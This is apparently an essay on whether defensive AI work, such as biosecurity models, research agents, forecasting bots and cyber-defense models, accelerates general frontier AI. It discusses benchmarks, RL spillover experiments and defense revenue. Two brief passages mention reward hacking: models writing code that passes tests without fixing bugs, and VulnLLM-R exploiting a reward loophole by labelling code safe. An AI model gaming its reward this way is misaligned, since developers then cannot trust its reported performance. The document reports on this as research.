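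METAGENE-1 is trained like a language model, by predicting the next piece of a sequence, but on genetic sequences instead of text. Its vocabulary has 1,024 tokens, nearly all of them short strings of genetic letters, and most of the fragments in its training data are only 100 to 300 letters long. Users cannot ask it a question or tell it to carry out a plan. Liu and colleagues write that such models lack "significant reasoning or control capabilities" on their own.

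The project also drew far more from general AI than it contributed. Liu and colleagues copied the design of Llama 2, Meta's open-weight language model, so they could use existing software and training methods. Their main contributions are a wastewater dataset, a model trained on it and tests for such models, none of which would help build a better chatbot.

METAGENE-1 detected human viruses better than other genetic models. In four tests of whether a fragment came from a virus that infects people, it averaged 92.96 on a scale where 100 is perfect and 0 is no better than chance, while the next best model, DNABERT-2, averaged 87.92. But the researchers had labeled a fragment as a pathogen only if two conventional methods matched it to known human viruses. The tests therefore show that the model can learn what database matching already finds, but not whether it would detect a virus that no database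 contains.

In a separate experiment that came closer to that goal, Liu and colleagues tested whether METAGENE-1 predicted unfamiliar sequences less accurately. The model separated wastewater fragments from human, mouse and random sequences with F1 scores of 0.91 to 0.94. Finding a new virus among thousands of harmless microbes would be much harder. About 41% of the fragments in the training data matched nothing in the classification database, so a warning system can't treat every unknown sequence as a threat. Better data and field trials would address this weakness more directly than a stronger general model.

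Protein models are similarly narrow. A structure model learns from known proteins to predict the shape a chain of amino acids will fold into. A design model starts with a desired shape or function and proposes chains that should have it. Both can speed up work on vaccines and drugs, but training on proteins doesn't teach a model to write software or run a long project.

Protein design is still dual use. Moulange considers it neutral between attack and defense, because it can improve a pathogen about as easily as a treatment. He thinks tools that detect engineered sequences or trace them to a laboratory favor defenders, because they deter attackers and give them no advantage. If he is right, a funder worried about both dual use and spillover should prefer detection models to design models.

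### How research agents work

In an outbreak, scientists might ask a research agent which existing drugs to try first. The best-documented examples come from ordinary medicine, but the steps would be much the same.

*Robin* (Ghareeb, Chang and colleagues, 2025) describes a system of the same name from FutureHouse, a research organization. A scientist gives Robin the name of a disease. Robin writes questions about it, and a search agent answers them from published papers. Robin uses the answers to propose ten mechanisms that might cause the disease, with a laboratory test for each. A language model ranks these proposals by comparing them two at a time. After searching more papers, Robin suggests 30 existing drugs, which the language model ranks in the same way. People choose from the top of the list, run the experiments and upload the results. Another agent analyzes the data, and Robin suggests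 what to try next.

Ghareeb and colleagues tried Robin on a common cause of blindness. It reviewed roughly 550 papers and, in the second round of experiments, identified ripasudil, a drug approved in Japan for glaucoma, as a possible treatment. In cells, ripasudil increased the process Robin had chosen to target, by 7.5-fold in Robin's analysis but only 1.75-fold in a human analysis. A difference that large is a good reason to have a person check the numbers.

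Robin used OpenAI's o4-mini to summarize papers and generate ideas, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet to judge the ideas. Both were older models by 2026, so producing useful drug suggestions did not require today's frontier models.

Google's Co-Scientist has a more elaborate scaffold. *Accelerating scientific discovery with Co-Scientist* (Gottweis, Weng et al., 2025) describes separate agents that generate hypotheses, criticize them, rank them through debates and combine or refine the best ones. Each agent runs on Gemini, Google's general model, with its own instructions. Scientists can add ideas or change the direction at any point. Across 203 research goals, the hypotheses earned higher ratings as the system used more computing time, but the ratings came from the system's own tournament. In a blind test on 11 biomedical problems, outside experts preferred its hypotheses to those of the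 other AI systems.

Agents of this kind get most of their ability from the underlying general model. A scaffold can require a second opinion or a literature search, but the model has to understand the papers and spot a weak argument. Gottweis and colleagues expect Co-Scientist to improve with newer models. Their own comparison supports this, since two of the newer reasoning models at the time, OpenAI's o3-mini-high and DeepSeek R1, were competitive with Co-Scientist while using much less computing.

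OpenAI scaled up this approach in a project with the company PerturbAI and Scripps Research, which it described in October 2026 in *Using thousands of AI agents to uncover new leads in biological data*. Nearly 2,000 agents took 32 minutes to analyze how disrupting 1,947 genes affected mouse brains, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI's GPT-Rosalind Finds Mouse-Brain Research Leads in 32 Minutes* (2026). The data covered about 7.7 million cells.

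The agents ran on GPT-Rosalind, which OpenAI calls a specialized model for the life sciences and offers only to organizations it has approved. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-Rosalind-5.5* (2026) presents the June version, which has the same version number as the general model GPT-5.5 and probably builds on it. If so, GPT-Rosalind is specialized in a very different way from METAGENE-1, and a developer who wanted a better GPT-Rosalind would have a reason to train a better general model first.

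### Changing the model but not the scaffold

Comparing Robin with Co-Scientist could not show how much the model matters, because their scaffolds differ too. This is a common problem. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) point out in *BioMedArena* that the same model can get different scores on the same biomedical benchmark because researchers give it different scaffolds and tools.

In *From Scientific Observations to Mechanisms*, Xie, Long and colleagues (2026) report the most informative test with a fixed scaffold. They built 300 tasks from papers in 14 scientific fields. In each task, a hidden mechanism generates data, and an agent has to explain in writing how the data arose. A separate language model reads only that explanation and predicts whether a measurement will rise, fall or stay the same under new conditions. The score is the share of predictions that agree with the hidden mechanism.

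Xie and colleagues ran several models in two coding scaffolds, OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude Code. These are the results without any added scientific instructions:

| Scaffold | Model | Easy tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Codex | GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.6% | 49.3% |
| Codex | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 41.4% | 31.2% |
| Codex | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 40.9% | 28.7% |
| Claude Code | Claude Sonnet 5 | 43.7% | 28.8% |
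| Claude Code | DeepSeek-V4-Flash (open-weight) | 49.2% | 34.0% |
| Claude Code | GLM-5.2 (open-weight) | 45.7% | 28.7% |

Within Codex, replacing DeepSeek-V4-Flash with GPT-5.6 Sol added 23 percentage points on easy tasks and 18 on hard ones. Moving DeepSeek-V4-Flash from Codex to Claude Code added about 8 and 3 points. Switching to the strongest model therefore helped more than switching scaffolds. But GPT-5.6 Sol was an exception among the models tested, since Claude Sonnet 5, also a closed model, did no better in Claude Code than the open-weight models did.

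The size of the gap is uncertain. Agents had 30 minutes per task and, depending on the setup, gave no valid answer on 11 to 86 of the 300 tasks. Xie and colleagues scored each of these as if the agent had proposed nothing, so a slow model could lose points even if its ideas were no worse. Even GPT-5.6 Sol scored far below a correct written description of the mechanism, which scored 83% to 88%.

Scaffolds designed for science did not help. AI-Scientist-v2, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, scored below the same model in Codex, and AutoDiscovery did much worse on a subset of 40 tasks. Giving agents a summary of how the measurements varied across conditions raised scores by 10 points for both GPT-5.6 Sol and DeepSeek-V4-Flash. For DeepSeek-V4-Flash, this data preparation produced a little under half the gain of switching to GPT-5.6 Sol.

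Frontier models had a clear advantage in *BioStudyBench* (2026), but access to data and tools made a bigger difference. Eight models tried to reproduce findings from 25 recent biomedical studies. With data and tools, the frontier model GPT-6 Astra passed 94.7% of the tasks, the open-weight GLM 5.3 passed 81.3%, and the small open-weight Qwen3.8 27B passed 56.0%. Without them, GPT-6 Astra passed only 50.7%, less than either open-weight model with them. The gap between GPT-6 Astra and GLM 5.3 amounts to only three or four of the 25 studies, and a model could pass a task without working out the answer from the data.

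The difference may be smaller still when the task is summarizing existing evidence. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) reports that open-weight models were competitive with closed ones when both ran in the same scaffold. Qwen3.5-9B, a small general model, outscored DR Tulu, a small model built for research, by 0.248 to 0.145 on a measure of factual accuracy. However, the open-weight models may have seen some of the test material in training, which would inflate their scores.

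A team can therefore start with an open-weight model for a literature review, but it has more reason to pay for a frontier model if it wants new explanations for puzzling data, at least until open-weight models do that equally well.

### When the laboratory sets the pace

Better ideas speed up a project only if a lack of good ideas was slowing it down. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biology with mathematics, where a computer can often check a proposed solution immediately and at almost no cost. AI systems can generate huge numbers of candidate solutions to mathematical problems and keep the ones that work. In biomedicine, each test is "slow, costly, and partially informative".

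Suppose a new treatment takes three months of reading and planning and 21 months of experiments, trials and manufacturing. A model that did all the reading and planning instantly would save three of the 24 months, or 12.5%. A smarter model would save no more time unless it also shortened the other 21 months.

But a stronger model might also choose better experiments. Avoiding one six-month round of failed tests would save twice as much time as instant planning. The value of a frontier model in biology depends largely on whether it can choose better experiments, and the evidence so far is thin. Robin and Co-Scientist both produced ideas that succeeded in laboratory tests, but scientists were closely involved. The most useful experiment would give a strong and a weak model the same scaffold, send both sets of ideas to the same laboratory, and count how many from each set worked.

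Stronger models could also help people interpret results. OpenAI introduced a test of 100 routine laboratory tasks because many benchmarks leave out the failures, ambiguous images and conflicting observations that real experiments produce. *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* reports gains from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra, but also that models still fall short in some areas.

After laboratory work, a product must still go through clinical trials, manufacturing and distribution, and commercial decisions can stop it at any point. Moulange cites GlaxoSmithKline, which spent 24 years on a tuberculosis vaccine, then largely set it aside for a shingles vaccine that used the same technology.

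Moulange also complains that developers often release a biological AI tool without checking whether vaccine makers need it or can use it. He wants randomized trials to measure how much a tool helps expert defenders, and he wants those defenders to get the newest models first. Some academics he knows went without reasoning models for months after others had them. Giving these people access to existing models could add protection quickly, and it wouldn't give developers a reason to train more AI.

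### Forecasting

Better forecasts could give governments more time to prepare for an epidemic or a conflict, and Forethought includes forecasting tools among its priorities. The forecasting website Metaculus has compared AI systems, which it calls bots, with professional forecasters since 2024. In each comparison, a team of the best bots and a team of ten professionals forecast the same events before anyone knows the outcome.

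Forecasting bots have nearly caught up with human forecasters. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) reports that the bot team trailed by 0.26 points per question, a gap well within what chance could produce, down from 1.25 points in spring 2026 and 20.03 in the second quarter of 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reaches a similar conclusion about its own group of elite forecasters on a separate benchmark.

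Better general models account for much of this progress. *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's results, found that using a frontier model made the biggest difference to a bot's score in the first four tournaments. By fall 2025, 34 of 39 surveyed bot makers used one, and scaffolds began to set the winners apart. The top five bots with scaffolds beat a plain version by 5 to 11 points per question. Frontier models were improving by about 0.9 points a month, so a good scaffold added roughly as much as six to twelve months of progress in the underlying model.

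The bot team closed the gap by gaining about 19 points in the roughly nine months between the second quarter of 2025 and spring 2026. At 0.9 points a month, better base models would explain about eight of those points. Scaffolds, bot makers' choices and luck would have to explain the rest. This estimate is rough because Metaculus calculated the monthly trend and the team scores in different ways.

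In spring 2026, Metaculus also tested 65 of its own bots with a fixed scaffold and the same prompt. The bot with GPT-5.1 came first with an average of 11.3 points, ahead of one with the newer GPT-5.2 at 8.6 and one with DeepSeek 3.2, an open-weight model, at 7.2. The margins of error overlap, so the order of these models is uncertain. None of the 65 bots finished in the top ten of the main tournament, although a similarly simple bot won it in early 2025.

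Training a model specifically for forecasting can make up for a weaker base model. Mantic trained the open-weight model GPT-OSS-120b with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries tasks and its developer adjusts it toward the attempts that score well. According to the review, the trained model matched Gemini 3 Pro. Lightning Rod's *AI reaches human superforecaster range* (2026) describes a small forecasting model that runs on a single chip and performs about as well as much larger ones, though the company sells the model and so has an interest in the result. Much of the evidence for such models comes from questions about past events, where the answer can leak in through training data or search results.

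A defender who needs good forecasts of ordinary events can therefore nearly match frontier models with an older or open-weight model and some engineering. But tournament results are weak evidence of how well any model would predict a rare disaster, because the questions usually resolve within months and concern things like Tesla's quarterly deliveries.

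## Does training a model for defense make it better at everything?

Training a model to find and fix software flaws may make it better at coding and reasoning. Only this effect, of defensive training on general ability, counts as spillover. Training a model in coding and reasoning may also make it better at finding flaws, and people sometimes cite evidence for one effect as if it supported the other.

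### From general ability to defensive skill

Anthropic attributes Mythos Preview's security skill to its general ability in coding and reasoning. In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) also credit greater autonomy and write, "We did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to have these capabilities." In their tests on roughly 7,000 entry points into open-source programs, Mythos Preview took full control of ten programs, while the earlier Opus 4.6 took full control of none.

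Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model reports large gains in software engineering, reasoning, computer use, office work and research assistance, as one would expect if the security skill came from a general improvement. But it describes the training data only in broad categories, such as internet text, private datasets and text generated by other models. It doesn't list the tasks the model practiced, so outsiders can't check this explanation.

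The claim is also narrower than it sounds, because "these capabilities" refers to finding and exploiting unknown flaws. A developer could truthfully make the same claim after training a model on thousands of ordinary software repairs, some of which happened to fix security bugs.

*Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026), a blog post by someone who trains language models, offers a rival explanation: Anthropic probably used reinforcement learning to train Mythos Preview directly on cyberattack and defense tasks. The blogger has no inside information and calls the idea highly speculative. One reason for it is that the model improved enormously at security, substantially at software engineering and less at most other things, and the blogger thinks gains this uneven usually come from targeted training. Anthropic also regularly tested its models for dangerous cyber skills and could have turned those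 tests into training tasks.

These explanations have different implications for spillover. If Anthropic is right, a laboratory can get a powerful defensive tool without aiming for one, just by building a model that programs better. Because the skill wouldn't have come from defensive training, it wouldn't by itself show that such training advances frontier AI. This explanation also weakens the argument that someone has to train these models for the sake of defense, since the commercial value of better programming would probably be reason enough to train them.

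If the blogger is right, Anthropic did train for security, but the gains were largest there. The blogger predicts that other developers could probably reach similar cyberattack skill within a year by giving existing open-weight models the same kind of training. That would help attackers, but it would also mean strong defensive skill doesn't require a stronger general model.

Experiments with small models support Anthropic's explanation less than one might expect. *Cyber-Zero* (Zhuo, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested models on capture-the-flag challenges, in which a player typically breaks into a deliberately flawed system to retrieve a secret string. Two of the models, both called SWE-agent-LM, had received extra training in software engineering. The smaller one, with 7 billion parameters, solved nothing. The larger one, with 32 billion, solved an average of 12.7% of the challenges, while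 a Qwen2.5 model of the same size without the extra training solved 23.2%. A follow-up by the same group, *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025), lists scores identical to the Qwen2.5 model's under the name Qwen2.5-Coder, the model from which SWE-agent-LM was made. If that label is correct, the gap shows the effect of the extra training.

Zhuo and colleagues conclude that debugging skills do not transfer to security, but their other results suggest a milder conclusion. The smaller model failed because it could no longer follow basic instructions, a sign that narrow training had left it unable to handle unfamiliar tasks. When the researchers then trained all the models on security examples, the coding models scored close to the ordinary Qwen models of the same size. The smaller one reached 16.7%, against 16.8%, and the larger one reached 26.3%, against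 27.9%. The extra coding practice had done little lasting harm, but it had given the models no advantage in security.

Nie and colleagues got a similar result with VulnLLM-R, the small flaw-detecting model that outscored its much larger teachers. They added a public collection of worked problems in math, coding and science to its training data. They report that neither the whole collection nor the coding part alone helped the model detect flaws, though they give no figures. They suspect the base model had already seen plenty of similar material.

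These experiments don't refute Anthropic's claim, because training on a few thousand more coding examples of a familiar kind is very different from the broad advance between two generations of frontier models. But they do show that, at least in small models, coding practice doesn't automatically produce security skill.

### Why patching suits reinforcement learning

Spillover depends on the opposite effect, from defense to general ability. The case for expecting it begins with how well patching suits reinforcement learning.

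This training rewards attempts that score well, so it works best on tasks that are hard to do but easy to check. Patching is a good example because automated tests can score each repair without anyone reading the code. The developer hides the tests from the model, which might otherwise write code that passes them without fixing the underlying mistake.

Mehta, Ritchie and Chen (2026), in *Cross-Benchmark Transfer from RL on Agentic Coding Tasks*, used this kind of grading for general coding. They work at Surge AI, a company that sells training data and so benefits if customers believe that a small set of well-made tasks improves a model broadly. For tasks that change existing software, their reward is:

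reward = (share of requested checks passed) × (1 if all existing behavior still works, otherwise 0)

An attempt that meets 3 of 12 requested checks scores 0.25, but an attempt that breaks one of 100 existing behaviors scores 0 even if it meets all 12 checks. The same rule would suit a security patch. For example, the hidden checks could be 12 malicious inputs that the repaired program must reject. A patch would get partial credit for rejecting three of them, but no credit for rejecting all 12 if it also prevented customers from logging in.

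Partial credit matters most on hard tasks. The model attempts each task several times, and training compares those attempts with one another, so the model learns nothing when they all get the same score. Under all-or-nothing scoring, if each attempt succeeds with probability q, then eight attempts all succeed or all fail with probability q⁸ + (1 − q)⁸. This happens 43% of the time when q is 10%, and 66% of the time when q is 5%.

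Partial credit lets the model learn from many of these cases. Suppose four attempts score 0.75, 0.5, 0.25 and 0. All-or-nothing scoring would treat them alike, because none finished the job. With partial credit, training can subtract the average score, 0.375, from each score and divide by the standard deviation, which gives +1.34, +0.45, −0.45 and −1.34. The model then learns to act more as it did in the two better attempts and less as it did in the other two.

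Detecting flaws is harder to reward well than patching them. When Nie and colleagues gave VulnLLM-R a round of reinforcement learning, it got worse. Flagging a flaw earned full credit only if the model also named the right type, which was much harder than calling the code safe. The model began calling more code safe and missed many more real flaws. The researchers blame a loophole in their reward. A model that has to write a patch can't exploit that loophole, because leaving the code unchanged fails the hidden tests.

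Patching is attractive to anyone training a general model because public software contains a huge number of past flaws and repairs, and each one can become a training task with an automatic grader.

### What training on coding tasks improves

Mehta and colleagues tested whether training of this kind carries over by training Kimi K2.7 Code, an open-weight model with about a trillion parameters, on 1,700 tasks written by experts. The model had to make a requested change to real software in 1,000 of the tasks and produce a specified result from a command line in the other 700. They went through the tasks roughly once, on 64 Nvidia H200 chips, and adjusted only a small set of added parameters.

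They then tested the model on six outside benchmarks. None shared a task with the training set, and four came out after the researchers had collected it.

| Benchmark | What the model has to do | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-Bench Pro | Resolve reported issues in existing software | 60.1% | 64.8% |
| DeepSWE | Add substantial new features | 31.0% | 43.4% |
| Terminal-Bench 2.1 | Do command-line work, including some security and data science | 67.4% | 82.0% |
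| Terminal-Bench 3 | Do harder and longer command-line work | 1.4% | 12.1% |
| Terminal-Bench 4 | Do a revised set of the Terminal-Bench 3 tasks | 0.0% | 7.6% |
| SWE-Marathon | Build complete systems over many hours | 1 of 20 tasks | 5 of 20 tasks |

The overall improvement is very unlikely to be luck, but the individual figures are less certain. Mehta and colleagues ran the trained model once on each benchmark. The gains on SWE-Bench Pro and SWE-Marathon are not statistically significant on their own, and the starting score for Terminal-Bench 2.1 came from an outside tester.

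How the model improved is more informative than its scores. When the original model failed a DeepSWE task, it usually came close to succeeding. Its median failed attempt passed 86% of the tests for the requested feature. In one case, it built nearly all of a feature with 20 listed requirements but put two functions in the wrong place, which made 16 of 137 tests fail. The trained model put them where the instructions specified and passed every test.

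The trained model had also become better at checking its own work without a supplied answer. One SWE-Marathon task is to write a program that decompresses files, with no reference program for comparison. The model first wrote a compressor, used it to create test files, and confirmed that its decompressor recovered the originals. The training set had no tasks about compression. Mehta and colleagues conclude that the model learned "a way of finishing work" rather than new technical knowledge. They mostly studied tasks that the model had failed before training and passed afterward, so these cases illustrate the change but don't show how often it happened.

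Careful checking would help with almost any long job, including AI research. Terminal-Bench 3 and SWE-Marathon both include some machine-learning tasks, but their overall scores do not show how much the model improved on those. All six benchmarks test how well a model works as a coding agent, so the results show transfer only from some software work to other software work. The experiment did not test training on security patches, though it is reasonable to expect a similar effect because the tasks have the same form.

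Other work from the same group suggests that such habits can transfer between less similar tasks. Mehta and colleagues summarize an earlier project in which they trained a model on long office jobs that required several tools but no software engineering. The model's score on SWE-Bench Pro, a coding benchmark, rose from 20.5% to 26.3%. Training on coding may also improve office work, but the project did not measure that.

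Wei, Duchenne and colleagues (2025) present evidence in *SWE-RL* that coding practice helps outside coding. They used reinforcement learning to train Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, one of Meta's open-weight models, to fix reported bugs in open-source software. Their reward was simpler than hidden tests. A program scored how closely the text of the model's patch matched the patch the developers had adopted, from 0 to 1, or gave −1 if the answer was in the wrong format.

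The model's score on MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, rose from 63.2% to 73.7%, even though its additional training covered only software. Most of this gain came from formatting. The benchmark required answers in a particular form, which the original model often didn't use. When Wei and colleagues also accepted another common form, the score rose only from 70.9% to 73.7%, so the real gain in mathematics was probably closer to three points than ten.

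On the other tests, the model improved less when the tasks were less like its training. Its scores rose from 60.5% to 71.6% and from 61.9% to 75.5% on two tests of predicting a program's inputs or outputs. On MMLU, a broad exam in subjects such as history, law and medicine, its score rose only from 86.49% to 86.82%. Its scores on two tests of using software libraries did not change. Bug-fixing practice made this model better at reasoning about code and perhaps slightly better at mathematics, but not better at everything.

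### What happens when the training is about security

Two small security models come closer to measuring spillover directly. *Llama-3.1-FoundationAI-SecurityLLM-Reasoning-8B Technical Report* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a model from the networking company Cisco. Cisco trained it first on worked examples and then with reinforcement learning, which raised its MATH score from 33.1% to 43.3%. Its score on one test of security knowledge fell by 2.4 points. The reinforcement learning included math problems and instruction-following tasks along with security questions, so the math problems, rather than spillover from security training, may explain the entire gain in math.

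Suryanto, Naseer and colleagues (2026) report in *RedSage* that their security model scored up to 5.05 points above comparable models on a set of general benchmarks. They conclude that security training can help improve general reasoning. However, their model also trained on general material at every stage. They mixed general educational text into the security text so that the model wouldn't forget what it already knew, which suggests that they expected security text alone to erode general ability. They later added general instructions and conversations.

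The capture-the-flag studies avoid this problem because they trained their models only on security. In Cyber-Zero, one language model simulated the contestant and another simulated the computer under attack. After training on 9,464 of the resulting records, Qwen3-32B solved an average of 33.4% of the challenges, up from 22.0%. In the follow-up, Zhuo and colleagues reached 31.9% with only 486 records from real computer environments. But the main results of both studies cover only security benchmarks. Running the same models on a few general benchmarks before and after training would have taken little effort and shown whether the new skill came with general gains or losses.

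So none of these studies isolates the effect of security training on general ability, because every study that measured general ability also trained its models on general material. The studies that trained models only on security material measured security skills instead.

### Why the results differ

The training method may explain part of the disagreement. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate worked examples, including their format and style. Reinforcement learning rewards the model's own successful attempts, which puts less pressure on it to change habits that already work. Mehta and colleagues cite two comparisons that favor reinforcement learning. Chu and colleagues (2025) found that its benefits carried over to new versions of a task, while supervised fine-tuning led to memorization. Huan and colleagues (2026) found that mathematical training helped more in other fields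 when it used reinforcement learning.

*SWE-RL* also compares its reinforcement learning model with a supervised version trained on the same software repairs, along with general coding and conversation data. Wei and colleagues report that, on average, the supervised model got worse outside its main task while the reinforcement learning model improved. Whether the supervised model got worse depends on how strictly the mathematics is graded. Averaged over the five kinds of outside task, it lost about 1.3 points under strict grading but gained about 0.7 under lenient grading. The reinforcement learning model gained about 5.4 and 3.8 points, respectively. The evidence that supervised training damages general ability is therefore weaker than the reported decline suggests, though reinforcement learning still transferred better under both grading methods.

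The breadth of the training tasks probably matters too. Surge AI's tasks covered many pieces of software and many kinds of command-line work, each with its own list of requirements. A model could do well on all of them only by learning something that helped across them, such as rereading the instructions before declaring the job done. VulnLLM-R was trained to judge only whether a piece of code contains a flaw and, if so, what type. A model can improve at that without learning anything useful for writing software or managing a long job.

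Model size may matter for a related reason. The clear gains came from models with 70 billion and a trillion parameters, and the disappointing results from models with 7 billion to 32 billion. A large model has usually learned most of the relevant knowledge already, so a little practice can make it use that knowledge more reliably, while a small model may lack the knowledge. Mehta and colleagues cite an argument by Yue and colleagues (2025) that much of the benefit of reinforcement learning comes from making a model more likely to choose solutions it could already find. The many near misses on DeepSWE fit this argument.

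The development of VulnLLM-R is weak evidence for the same conclusion. Other researchers had found that when a model learns math or general coding from worked examples, those with wrong answers do little harm, because the model can still learn from them how to structure its reasoning. But Nie and colleagues found that removing examples with wrong answers was especially useful for security. They believe their small model had to learn facts about security flaws as well as a way of reasoning.

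A plausible explanation for the pattern is that working habits transfer widely, unlike specialized facts. If so, training on long patching jobs, which reward planning, testing and care, would improve a model's other skills more than training it to name types of flaw. This is still a hypothesis, because the studies differ in method, breadth and size, and no comparison among them varies only one of these. For now, someone judging a project can reasonably expect a large model that practices long patching jobs to improve at other software work, but should be much less confident about gains outside software.

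### The missing experiment

A controlled experiment could replace much of this guesswork. Researchers would make several copies of one open-weight model. They would use reinforcement learning to train one copy on security patches with hidden tests and another on ordinary coding tasks of similar length and difficulty, with the same reward and computing power. They would train a third only to detect flaws, and a fourth just enough to learn the required answer formats, since the *SWE-RL* results show how much formatting alone can change a score.

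Researchers would then test the original model and every copy on security, ordinary coding, mathematics, general knowledge, office work and AI research. Each test would need several runs, including some in scaffolds the models had not used in training. Repeating the experiment with small and large models, and with supervised fine-tuning, would separate the explanations that are confounded in the existing studies.

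The copy trained on ordinary coding is essential because a developer that doesn't train on security will usually train on something else. Suppose the original model scores 40 on a test of general coding, the security copy scores 45 and the ordinary-coding copy scores 47. If the developer would otherwise not have trained the model further, the five points gained from security training are all spillover. But if it would have used the same computing power to train on ordinary coding, security training has left the model's score two points lower than it would have been.

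A government institute or a well-funded university group could probably afford an experiment on this scale. Surge AI's training run used 64 chips for 108 rounds of 128 attempts, and some of the copies could have far fewer than a trillion parameters. Building the matched tasks would probably be harder than finding the computing power, because someone would have to collect security flaws with reliable tests and pair them with ordinary bugs that are equally hard to fix.

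Frontier developers could answer the question for their own models by repeating part of a training run without the security tasks and publishing both versions' scores on general benchmarks. The comparison would also show how much difference it makes to keep defensive data out of general training.

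## Does demand for defense pay for stronger models?

Defensive work can speed up general AI through money, rivalry and reusable tools, even when no model learns anything from it. It can also slow general progress by taking people and chips away from other work.

### Credits and sales

Anthropic committed up to $100 million in credits to Project Glasswing, the best-known sum in defensive AI. None of it is revenue, because Anthropic bears the cost of running the model for its partners. OpenAI announced a smaller gift of the same kind, $10 million in grants for using its models, in *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026). If both companies valued these gifts at their usual prices, the gifts probably cost them less than the stated amounts.

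Free use can lead to paid use, since a bank that has built its code reviews around a model will probably pay for access when its credits run out. But prices are falling. In November, vetted security and biomedical organizations could apply to use Claude Mythos 5.2 at $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). That is 32% of what Anthropic had planned to charge for Mythos Preview. A scan that cost $10,000 at the old prices would cost $3,200 at the new ones if it used the same number of tokens, so Anthropic earns less unless customers run more than three times as many scans.

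Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI appears to have published what it earns from security customers, and there seems to be no public total for government spending on defensive AI. Even the companies might struggle to calculate their security revenue. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2, the version with stronger safeguards that Anthropic sells to everyone. A programmer who asks Fable to write a feature and check it for security flaws is buying ordinary coding and defense at once.

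Anthropic promotes Fable 5.2 for coding, finance and the sciences, so it probably didn't train the model mainly for security customers. But their spending can help fund its successor.

### How much revenue would change the pace

*Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* (Todd, 2026) describes a flywheel in which revenue pays for more computing power, which helps produce better models, which bring in more revenue. The revenue of leading AI companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. Sales for defensive uses would have to be very large to be noticeable within this growth.

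Josh You reports in *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. At that quarter's rate, the company spends the equivalent of all its Glasswing credits in less than a day.

Suppose security customers pay Anthropic $1 billion a year, of which they would have spent $600 million on its models anyway, for other purposes. Half of the remaining $400 million covers the cost of running the models. That leaves $200 million, or 0.5% of Anthropic's annual computing bill of about $40 billion. If this bill is growing fourfold a year, the extra money lets Anthropic reach any given level of spending slightly sooner:

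days gained = 365 × ln(1 + s) ÷ ln(4)

Here s is the extra money as a share of existing spending. With s at 0.005, Anthropic gains a little over one day. If defense somehow added 10% to Anthropic's spending, or $4 billion a year, the company would gain about 25 days.

This calculation leaves out investment and chip supply. Investors pay for revenue they expect, so a striking success in finding flaws could raise much more money than the sales themselves. But extra money does little for a developer that can't get enough chips. The example still shows that defensive revenue must reach billions of dollars before it can directly shorten the schedule by weeks, unless the flywheel greatly multiplies its effect.

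### Rival programs in 2026

On April 16, nine days after the Glasswing announcement, OpenAI said that leading security firms were joining its competing program, Trusted Access for Cyber, which gives vetted defenders access to GPT-5.4-Cyber. OODA Loop's *The AI cybersecurity boom may be creating a bigger problem* describes this model as a variant of GPT-5.4, so OpenAI was adapting a model it already had. Nine days is far too short to plan and train a frontier model, and OpenAI may have prepared the variant before Anthropic announced anything. Rivalry could have affected when OpenAI released the variant and how it presented it, but could hardly have affected what OpenAI had already trained.

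By June, OpenAI had another defensive program, Daybreak, and had released GPT-5.5. Anthropic had released Mythos 5, which it rated only modestly above Mythos Preview on security tests. Epoch AI found GPT-5.5 close in security skill to an early internal version of Mythos Preview, but well behind the version Glasswing's partners received. Training and testing such a model takes months, so OpenAI had probably begun work on GPT-5.5 before Glasswing. The two companies were competing to build better general models regardless of their cyber programs.

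Models that developers planned after April would be more informative. No public evidence seems to show that a rival's cyber program made either company start a training run, enlarge one or add security tasks to it. But the lack of public evidence is only weak evidence that this didn't happen, because developers keep such plans secret. The evaluation group METR got unusual access to Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), and Anthropic still redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said it was removing confidential information that could speed up other AI developers.

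In August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Amazon Web Services, Microsoft and more than 100 other companies jointly warned organizations that they had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks, according to Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026). Their open letter, published as OpenAI's *A call for collective action on cyber defense*, is mostly about getting help to defenders. The signatories want AI companies to provide access to models, funding and hands-on support, and they want governments to pay for security at hospitals, water utilities and other services with small budgets. They don't specify amounts, and much of any public money would probably go to staff and to replacing old systems, which the letter also recommends.

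The signatories make no commitments about training new models. They advise organizations to use "capable, lower-cost models for broad coverage" and save frontier models for the hardest problems. If organizations follow this advice, much defensive work will earn developers little revenue per job and give them little reason to train stronger models.

But the signatories also want security companies to test defenses continuously against frontier cyber capabilities. A company that does this has to buy access to each new model, because testing against the previous one no longer shows what the best-equipped attackers could do. Every release would then create some of its own demand. Programmers who want the best coding model already give developers a similar incentive, and nobody has measured how much security customers add to it.

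### Tools that AI researchers can reuse

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four kinds of work: choosing ideas, designing experiments, running them and analyzing the results. Designing an experiment includes writing and debugging code and collecting data. Running a large experiment includes spreading it over many machines and watching for failures.

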